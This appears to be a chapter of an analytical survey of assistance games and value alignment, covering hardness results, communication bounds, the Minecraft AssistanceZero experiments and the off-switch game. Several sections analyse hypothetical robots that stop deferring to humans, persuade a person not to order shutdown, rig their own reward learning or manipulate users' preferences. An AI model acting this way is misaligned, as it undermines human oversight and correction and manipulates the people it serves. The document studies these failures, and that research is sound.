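The hardness result depends on two classes of problems, NP and RP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. RP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm always returns no when the answer is no, and returns yes at least half the time when the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

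*Unless RP = NP, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can guarantee vanishing average regret for any α above 1 − 1/e, if the regret bound must also be polynomial in the size of the game.*

The proof starts from a known problem called maximum coverage, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. The tray game is the same problem in another form, with the trays as sets, the items as elements and k buttons. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show this by translating solutions in both directions:

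- Given any k trays, assign one to each button. The patient presses a button whose tray contains the item she wants. If all items are equally likely, the average reward is the share of items that the k trays cover.
- Given any policy for the robot, take the trays it brings in response to the k buttons. The patient can never get an item that is on none of them, so the average reward is at most the share of items they cover. (If the robot's policy is random, we can quickly find a non-random one that does at least as well with the same human policy.)

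Finding a good joint policy is therefore at least as hard as finding a good choice of sets. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover every element from collections in which any k sets cover at most slightly over 63.2% of the elements.

Suppose a fast learning algorithm guaranteed 70%. We could run it on a tray game with randomly drawn items. If some k trays cover everything, the average reward must approach at least 70%, so there is a good chance that one of the joint policies the algorithm tries covers well over 63.2% of the items. If no k trays cover much more than 63.2%, no policy it tries can either. We could therefore tell Feige's two cases apart, with errors in only one direction, and RP would equal NP.

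Pressing a button in the tray game affects the reward only through the tray it brings, so the difficulty does not depend on any conflict between teaching and earning rewards. Finding the best policy is hard even if we know all the rewards and how likely each preference is, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of information either.

But the theorem is about the worst case. With two buttons and 100 trays, a computer can try all 4,950 pairs of trays. With 20 buttons there are about 5 × 10²⁰ choices, too many to try, but many collections of trays will still be easy. If the patient has a separate button for each item, no search is needed. The theorem implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee losing less than 37% of the achievable value in every game, not that a real assistant will lose that much.

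### Preferences that respond to earlier play

The 63% guarantee holds for any sequence of θ values that does not depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary instead picks each θ after seeing all the earlier rounds, the average regret need not vanish, however much computing power the players have.

Their example is a guessing game with three possible preferences. The assistant earns 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. The human has only two signals, so a joint policy can assign separate signals to two of the preferences but has to leave out the third. Over the whole game, some preference comes up at most a third of the time, so the best policy in hindsight leaves out that one and is right at least two thirds of the time.

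The adversary can keep the players' average at or below one half. It knows how they choose their policies, but not the results of their upcoming random choices. If the assistant correctly identifies one of the first two preferences at most half the time, the adversary picks that preference. Otherwise, each of those two preferences has its own signal, which the assistant reads as that preference more than half the time. There are only two signals, so the assistant reads either one as the third preference less than half the time, and the adversary picks the third. The regret is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round.

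| Human signals | Preferences | Best policy in hindsight earns at least | Players earn at most | 63.2% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.506 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.575 |

The last column matters because the theorem is about ordinary regret (α = 1). The example also rules out the weaker guarantee when there are four or more signals, but not when there are two, because players who earn 0.5 then still get more than 63.2% of the best value.

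The proof also assumes that the human and the assistant randomize independently. If they shared a random number hidden from the adversary, they could use it to choose which of the three preferences to leave out each round, and any preference the adversary picked would be communicated correctly two thirds of the time.

This adversary is much more hostile than a person whose tastes change because of what an assistant shows her. Her preferences may respond to earlier rounds, but she doesn't pick the ones the assistant is least likely to understand. The result shows that the guarantee can't cover every way preferences might respond, though it may be possible to prove a guarantee for milder kinds of response.

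### How many bits does agreement take?

Even with unlimited computing power, the players have to exchange information. Nayebi (2025) studies how much they need to exchange in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives, each of which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every state of a task. The agents have private information and may start with different priors. They exchange messages until, for every objective, their expected values are very likely to be within ε of each other.

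Nayebi treats CIRL as a special case with two agents, one objective (the reward) and a common prior. He points out that the original work on CIRL left open how much coordination the two agents need.

His lower bound is that *for some objectives and some private information, every method of communication needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.*

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose a human and a robot each have a private number between 0 and 1. The objective is the average of the two numbers, and their estimates of it must be within ε = 0.01 of each other. After any given message from the human, the robot has one estimate, while the human's estimate still depends on her exact number. The two estimates can be within 0.01 of each other only if her number is in a range 0.04 wide, so she needs at least 25 different messages to cover all cases. That takes log₂ 25, or about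 4.6 bits. If ε were 0.001, she would need 250 messages, or about 8 bits. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 3.3 bits.

More objectives require more communication, because each one needs its own bits. The next table gives values of Nayebi's formula for two agents and ε = 0.01, with base-2 logarithms and without the unknown constant.

| Objectives | M × 2² × log₂ 100 | Time at one yes-or-no answer per second |
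|---|---|---|
| 10 | 266 bits | 4.4 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 26.6 million bits | 308 days |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 28.5 billion bits | about 900 years |

The constant matters here because two agents form only one pair, so the argument above guarantees about 4.6 bits per objective rather than the 26.6 in the table. For a million objectives, that is 4.6 million bits, or 54 days of answers. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which 30 yes-or-no features describe a situation and people have a separate objective for every combination of them.

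The growth with M depends on the objectives being unrelated. In Nayebi's proof, the agents' private numbers for one objective contain no information about those for any other. Human preferences, however, are related. Someone who hates noise at midnight probably hates it at 1 a.m. too, so a robot that has learned the first preference can guess the second without asking.

The N² part of the bound is less secure. Nayebi calculates how many bits one pair of agents needs and multiplies by the number of pairs, but a single message can help many pairs at once. Suppose ten agents want to agree on the average of their private numbers. They form 45 pairs but need only 18 messages if they pass a rounded running total down a line and then pass the result back. Each message has to be a little more precise than it would be with two agents, but the total number of bits grows roughly in proportion to N rather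 than N². This problem does not arise with one human and one robot.

Nayebi also proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement. For two agents and one objective, his method needs at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states and δ is the allowed probability of failure. D is often the larger term, because a task with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

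For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, his upper bound on the number of steps is extremely large. It has about 26 billion digits even with one state, one objective, a common prior and very loose requirements (ε = δ = 1/2). The bound applies to the time one particular method takes, so it is not evidence that agreement must take that long. In this example, two agents who know the objective have nothing to disagree about, because there is only one possible state.

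### Does pretraining already supply the bits?

The published version of this work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people have to reduce or prioritise the objectives. Nayebi prefers a small set of objectives that most people could agree on, such as the parts of his corrigibility proposal.

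One objection is that pretraining already gives a language model a great deal of information about what people value. A user may then need only a few bits to point the model to the right values, just as a short title can identify a long book.

Nayebi replies that a short pointer works only if the model has already narrowed down what the pointer could refer to. Learning to do that also takes bits, and the lower bound includes them whether the model receives them during pretraining or afterwards.

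This is right about the total, but in practice some bits are much easier to get than others. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) contains very roughly 10¹⁵ bits, about 40 million times as many as the formula gives for a million objectives. People wrote most of that text for other reasons, so using it takes no extra time from the user.

The text may not contain the right bits, and in Nayebi's worst case it contains none of them, because each agent's private numbers are independent of everything else in the world. Real people are similar enough that general text is a useful starting point, but a user still has to supply whatever is particular to her. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also suggests that more text about people's behaviour won't by itself separate their values from their mistakes.

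The published version also claims that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and the agents can sample only some of them, because they will miss rare states with very bad outcomes. For example, 10,000 random samples have about a 1% chance of including a state that comes up one time in a million. Nayebi therefore recommends checking the states that matter most for safety instead of covering all states evenly. This helps only if people know roughly which states those are.

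### Building houses in Minecraft

Early experiments with assistance games used small grids and about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* tests whether an assistant can learn to be useful when there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It uses a version of the building game Minecraft, with a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten types of block, one of which is air. The human knows which house she wants to build, and the assistant has to infer it from her actions. Both players receive a reward of 1 for every correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for every incorrect one.

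The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to build houses when it knew the goal, but was almost no help when it didn't. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do very little.

Their own algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go. The next table gives average results over 1,000 games with houses that were not in the training data. The "human" in these games is a computer model that imitates human players.

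| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or removed by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| The new algorithm | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With the new assistant, the simulated human did 21% less work and completed more of the house.

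This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the researchers fixed the human's policy and looked only for a good response to it. That is easy in the one-round tray game, where the robot can find the best tray for each button separately. Choosing both policies together is the hard part. The theorem is also about a game with a new preference in every round, whereas a Minecraft game has one goal and hundreds of moves. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference to future work.

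The results also don't show whether the assistant and the simulated human achieved more or less than 63% of the best joint policy's value, because nobody knows how well that policy would do in this game.

The experiment does show why an assistant may not need much communication even when the number of possible goals is huge. Identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals would take about 1,330 bits. But houses have a lot in common, and the assistant can help long before it knows the whole design. After watching the human outline a foundation, it digs out the rest of it. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the human removed one block, it removed the others at that height.

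The assistant was trained with a simulated human, but it also helped real people in a study. Participants who had the assistant needed significantly fewer actions than those building alone. They rated it almost as helpful as an expert human assistant, and considerably more helpful than one trained by imitation alone. The participants knew exactly which house they were supposed to build, and anyone could check the result block by block.

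## People whose preferences are incomplete or change

The participants in the Minecraft study each had one goal, knew it and kept it until the end of the game. CIRL likewise assumes that every human has a single reward function, knows it and never changes it. The man who said he wanted money showed what can go wrong when someone does not know his own reward function. Other people have no single reward function, or have one that changes, sometimes because of what the robot does.

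### Learning from a list of choices

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon recast the off-switch game as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message before the other acts. The private information is a cook's taste in risotto, and her message is a list of choices between recipes, such as one with 6.5 units of butter over one with 3.5. The robot estimates her utility function from the list and finds a recipe that might be better than her usual one. It can then cook the new recipe, ask her first or do nothing.

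Suppose the robot's best guess is that the new recipe is better by 1, and that her judgement of each recipe contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot treats its guess as certain, it calculates that asking is worth 0.76, because she has a 24% chance of wrongly rejecting the new recipe. Cooking the new recipe without asking is worth 1, so it doesn't ask. If the robot recognises that its guess has a standard deviation of 3, asking is worth about 1.65, because she will usually reject the new recipe if it is much worse.

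In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, Benavoli and his co-authors confirmed this pattern, which also occurs in the original game. A robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty in different ways made similar decisions, so a rough estimate of uncertainty did nearly as well as a more exact one.

Their longer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also considers how the robot should choose what to propose. Suppose one recipe is certainly better by 1, while another is equally likely to be better by 10 or worse by 5. If the cook judges perfectly, proposing the second gains 5 on average, because she rejects it when it is worse. A robot that maximises its chance of approval proposes the first. Benavoli and colleagues call this strategy "corporate", because it leads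 to many small proposals, and companies that charge per use profit from frequent exchanges.

### Two utilities in place of one

So far the cook has had one utility function. Suppose instead that someone choosing a job cares about interesting work and free time but has no fixed way to trade one for the other.

| Job | Interest | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

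A robot that knows these scores can reject C, because A and B each score higher on both counts, but it cannot choose between A and B. As with the accountant and the clown, this is a gap rather than a tie. If A's scores rise to 3.1 and 1.1, the employer prefers the new A to the old one but still cannot rank it against B.

Benavoli and colleagues consider two rules for choosing with several utilities. The first keeps every option that no other option beats on all the utilities. The second keeps only the options that are best on at least one utility. Both rules keep A and B and reject C. But if we add a job D that scores 2.9 on both utilities, the first rule keeps D and the second rejects it, because A is slightly more interesting and B has slightly more free time. The second rule therefore works poorly for people who like compromises.

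A robot can learn several utilities if people can answer "either" as well as name a favourite. In one illustration, it recovered two hidden utilities from 100 choices among 60 options. However, it could learn only how each utility orders the options, not how much more interesting A is than D.

### What happens when she has to pick one

People who compare a language model's answers to help train it usually have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues argue that having to pick makes a rational person look error-prone. They assume that she chooses by giving interest a weight w and free time a weight 1 − w, and that w varies a little from one occasion to the next.

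Job A then scores 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w and job B scores 3 − 2w, so she picks A whenever w is above one half. If w averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks A about 69% of the time and B about 31%. She never picks C, because no value of w gives it the highest score.

A robot that assumes a person has a single utility function and chooses with some noise concludes that she values A at 2.1 and B at 1.9, and that she chooses wrongly 31% of the time. If it is certain of these numbers, it expects a utility of about 2.04 from asking her and 2.1 from choosing A itself. It therefore stops asking her, even though neither of her answers was a mistake.

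Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion that current alignment methods are flawed from the start seems too strong, because forced choices can still reveal incomplete preferences. She always picks the improved A over the old one, although it is better by only 0.1, but she picks A over B only 69% of the time, even though their average scores differ by 0.2. An ordinary noisy chooser would be more consistent when the difference was larger. A designer who checked for this pattern could detect the second utility without changing the questions.

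### Does the robot still defer?

The off-switch theorem has to be restated when payoffs are lists of numbers. Benavoli and colleagues consider a human who has a current option and a robot that proposes another. They assume that a rational human accepts the proposal only if it is better on every utility, and they prove that, under this assumption, no other choice by the robot dominates deferring. For example, if she has job A and the robot proposes to move her to C, asking leaves her with A, while moving her without asking leaves her worse off on both utilities.

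The result covers only cases where one option beats the other outright. If she has job A and the robot is considering moving her to job B, asking leads to (3, 1) and acting leads to (1, 3), and neither is better. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then stays undecided and takes no action, which leaves her in job A. But this rule is an addition to the theorem. Without it, a robot that could pick any undominated option could move her to B without asking, a gap the original theorem does not have.

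### Obedience before everything else

Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any large one. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a robot's response to shutdown commands should not have this property. In their model, each option combines a task with a decision to shut down or stay on, and the human has already said whether she wants the robot to shut down. They require the robot's preferences about tasks and about shutdown to be independent, so the two utilities are added together.

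They prove that the robot can obey both commands in every case only if the utility of shutdown depends on which command she gave. A fixed bonus for staying on or shutting down has the same problem as a fixed score for shutdown. A robot could easily learn such a bonus by accident. If its training data don't record the command and people wanted it to stay on in 70% of the examples, it learns that staying on is better.

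A bonus for obeying whichever command she gave would work only if it exceeded what the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose a task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 15. The robot obeys when one task is at stake, but if disobeying lets it finish three tasks, it gains up to 30 and gives up only 15. Any finite bonus is too small for some number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the robot could no longer tell a good task from a bad one, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 5.

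The solution is a *lexicographic* utility, under which the robot compares obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. An obedient option with a task worth 2 beats a disobedient one with tasks worth a million, but loses to an obedient one with a task worth 5. Unlike Thornley's proposal, this gives the robot complete preferences. Nayebi's weighted sum has a similar effect with finite weights because he limits how much the task can be worth.

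A strict ranking can keep a robot from doing anything useful when it cannot be sure of the consequences of its actions. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, since any trip could kill someone. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and designers can model its consequences. But the same problem can arise with shutdown. Suppose a robot can spend all day testing its radio, which cuts the chance of missing a shutdown command from 0.0010% to 0.0009%. If it ranks options first by the probability of obeying, it tests the radio every day and never does any work.

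The model also takes the human's command as given, and the ranking does not stop the robot from influencing that command if it can. Suppose she is about to order shutdown, after which the task is worth 0. The robot could obey, which scores 1 for obedience and 0 for the task, or first persuade her to let it continue, which scores 1 for obedience and 10 for the task. Both options score the same for obedience, so the robot chooses persuasion for its higher task score.

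### A plan that changes the person

A robot that can persuade someone to give a different command may also be able to change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. In the extended model, θ stands for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each AI action can change θ as well as the state of the world, and people with different θs can evaluate the same event differently.

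Suppose an assistant plans a woman's evenings. She wants to write a novel, and she values an evening of writing at 10. The assistant could instead introduce her to a video game. She now values an evening with the game at 2, but after the first evening she would come to love it, and would then value the game at 12 and writing at only 4. She therefore prefers writing now, but would prefer the game once she had played it.

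Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is optimal under every θ the person could come to have. The designer has to decide whose evaluation counts before saying which policy is best. The table shows each plan's total value under three possible choices.

| Which preferences count | Novel, 3 evenings | Game, 3 evenings | Novel, 30 evenings | Game, 30 evenings |
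|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her present ones, throughout | 30 | 6 | 300 | 60 |
| The ones she has each evening | 30 | 26 | 300 | 350 |
| The ones she has at the end | 30 | 36 | 300 | 360 |

The second row is the *real-time reward* criterion. It favours the novel for up to four evenings and the game from the sixth, because the game's low score on the first evening matters less as the plan gets longer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning implicitly use this criterion, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In their example, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, but 100 each time after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The total over three steps is 100, so the system converts him. A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others.

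The first row, *initial reward*, looks safer because the assistant gains nothing by making her easier to please. Training an AI system by learning a person's reward function once and then optimising it comes close to this criterion. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories so that his preferences don't change. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

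Optimising for initial reward can also favour changing someone. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves only his present ambition has a reason to push him to become one.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious criterion, which rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. If we take this to mean that the old and new preferences must both favour the change, the assistant leaves the novelist alone. But it would also refuse to help someone overcome a phobia if he now valued treatment at 9 and doing nothing at 10, even though he would later value the treatment at 50.

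Carroll and colleagues compared eight criteria and found that each one either led to undesirable influence in some cases or was so risk-averse that doing nothing was often the only optimal behaviour. The comparison does not prove that every possible criterion fails. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

They also point out that the numbers may not be enough to determine the right answer. If we replace the video game with learning the violin and keep every number the same, many people will think the assistant should encourage the change. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

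### Questions that shape the answer

An assistant may change people's preferences even when it is only trying to learn them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were the same. People also tend to value something more after choosing it over an alternative, especially if their original preference was weak.

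A robot that chooses how a question is worded may therefore be able to choose the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In the main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor. She can ask her mother or her father which to be, and she adopts the goal recommended by the first parent she asks. The banker's goal is easy to achieve and worth 10, and the doctor's is worth 1. What she gains by choosing which parent to ask depends on what she expects each of them to say.

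| What the child expects | Average reward if she asks her mother | Average reward if she asks her father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

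Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the world alone determines the right reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it. It is *unriggable* if no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects to learn on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect evidence about a fixed fact to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. In the third row, the child picks her own goal by picking whom to ask, so she is not really learning.

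Rigging can make an agent do something that is worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother now lowers the reward by 2. If the child asks her father, the outcome is worth 10 by the banker's standard and 1 by the doctor's. If she asks her mother, it is worth 8 and −1. Asking the father is better by both standards, but she asks her mother because she will then judge the outcome as a banker and get 8, instead of judging it as a doctor and getting 1.

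An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They also proved a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one.

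A CIRL robot with a correct model avoids these problems because θ is drawn at random before the robot acts, and nothing the robot does can change it. In the office example, an expert demonstration moves the robot's estimate of θ from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, so the expected estimate is still 0.5. This protection depends on θ being fixed. If the novelist's assistant counts the preferences she will have at the end, its choice of plan affects which reward function it expects to learn, so it can rig the process by introducing her to the game.

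Armstrong and colleagues also propose a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The child could apply it by deciding in advance that her father's opinion counts whether or not she asks him, so she would gain nothing by avoiding him. But somebody still has to choose which parent's opinion counts and, in the other example, which version of the novelist to listen to.

### Is there a utility function to find?

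Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed formal description of human values is enough for robust alignment. He gives three reasons. The first is Hume's point about "is" and "ought", which Armstrong and Mindermann also made. The second is that values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. The third is that a powerful AI system changes the world, so the concepts it started with no longer fit it.

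He argues that in an assistance game, a robot can be unsure which utility function a person has but must assume that she has one. This is true of CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, because every possible θ corresponds to a reward function. The robot therefore assigns zero probability to the possibility that no reward function is right.

In the job example, suppose the robot assumes that the woman has a definite weight w for interest and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Jobs A and B are then both worth 2 on average. The robot expects 2.5 from asking her, because it assumes she will pick the job that her weight favours. If she has no such weight, the extra 0.5 does not exist. Once she has picked A, perhaps by tossing a coin, the robot concludes that w is above one half, values A at 2.5 and B at 1.5, and expects to gain less by asking her again.

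Spizzirri makes a philosophical argument rather than proving a theorem. The argument relies on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed, and Spizzirri acknowledges that he has not proved that every fixed approach must fail. Like Eckersley, he points out that a robot with gaps in its ranking still has to act, so he thinks using several utility functions only postpones the problem.

Picking arbitrarily may be less damaging than he suggests. If she has no preference between A and B, a robot that picks A does not go against her preferences, and any positive weights would still make it reject C. She does lose the chance to decide for herself, which may matter much more when she is choosing between two careers than between two sandwiches.

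### Can θ include richer preferences?

A defender of CIRL could reply that θ could include several utilities, or describe how a person's tastes develop and which changes she would welcome. Her current tastes would then be part of the state of the world, and θ would stay fixed.

For incomplete preferences, this reply requires changing the CIRL game. A CIRL robot averages over θ and ends up with a complete ranking, as the population example showed. To leave A and B unranked, the designer must replace the single reward with a list of rewards and add a rule for choosing between options when neither is better. Benavoli and colleagues do this, but their guarantee of deference is weaker.

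The reply does better with changing preferences. Suppose the novelist would like to learn to love the violin but doesn't want a game to take over her evenings. This is a stable preference about her own future, so θ can include it and the robot can ask her about it. The robot then encourages the violin but not the game, even though the two changes have the same numbers.

She may have no settled view, and Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the state does not determine whose evaluation should count. Suppose the robot is planning a single evening and gives probability p to the hypothesis that her later preferences are the right standard, and 1 − p to her present ones. The novel is worth 10 either way, because writing leaves her preferences as they are. The game's expected value is 12p + 2(1 − p), so the robot picks it if p is above 0.8.

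The robot cannot learn p by watching her. Under both hypotheses she chooses the novel today and would choose the game once she had come to love it, so p stays at the value the designer gave it. The robot could not tell the coffee-lover from the anti-rational coffee-hater for the same reason. The assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assumes the real-time criterion, scoring each round by the preference the human has in that round.

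The robot could ask her which standard she accepts. Her answer today is useful evidence if she has thought about it, but she might answer differently after a month with the game. Spizzirri gives a related example in which an AI assistant builds up its users' trust until they consent to things they would once have refused. Their consent is genuine by their present standards, but a robot that accepts it has already chosen those standards over their earlier ones.
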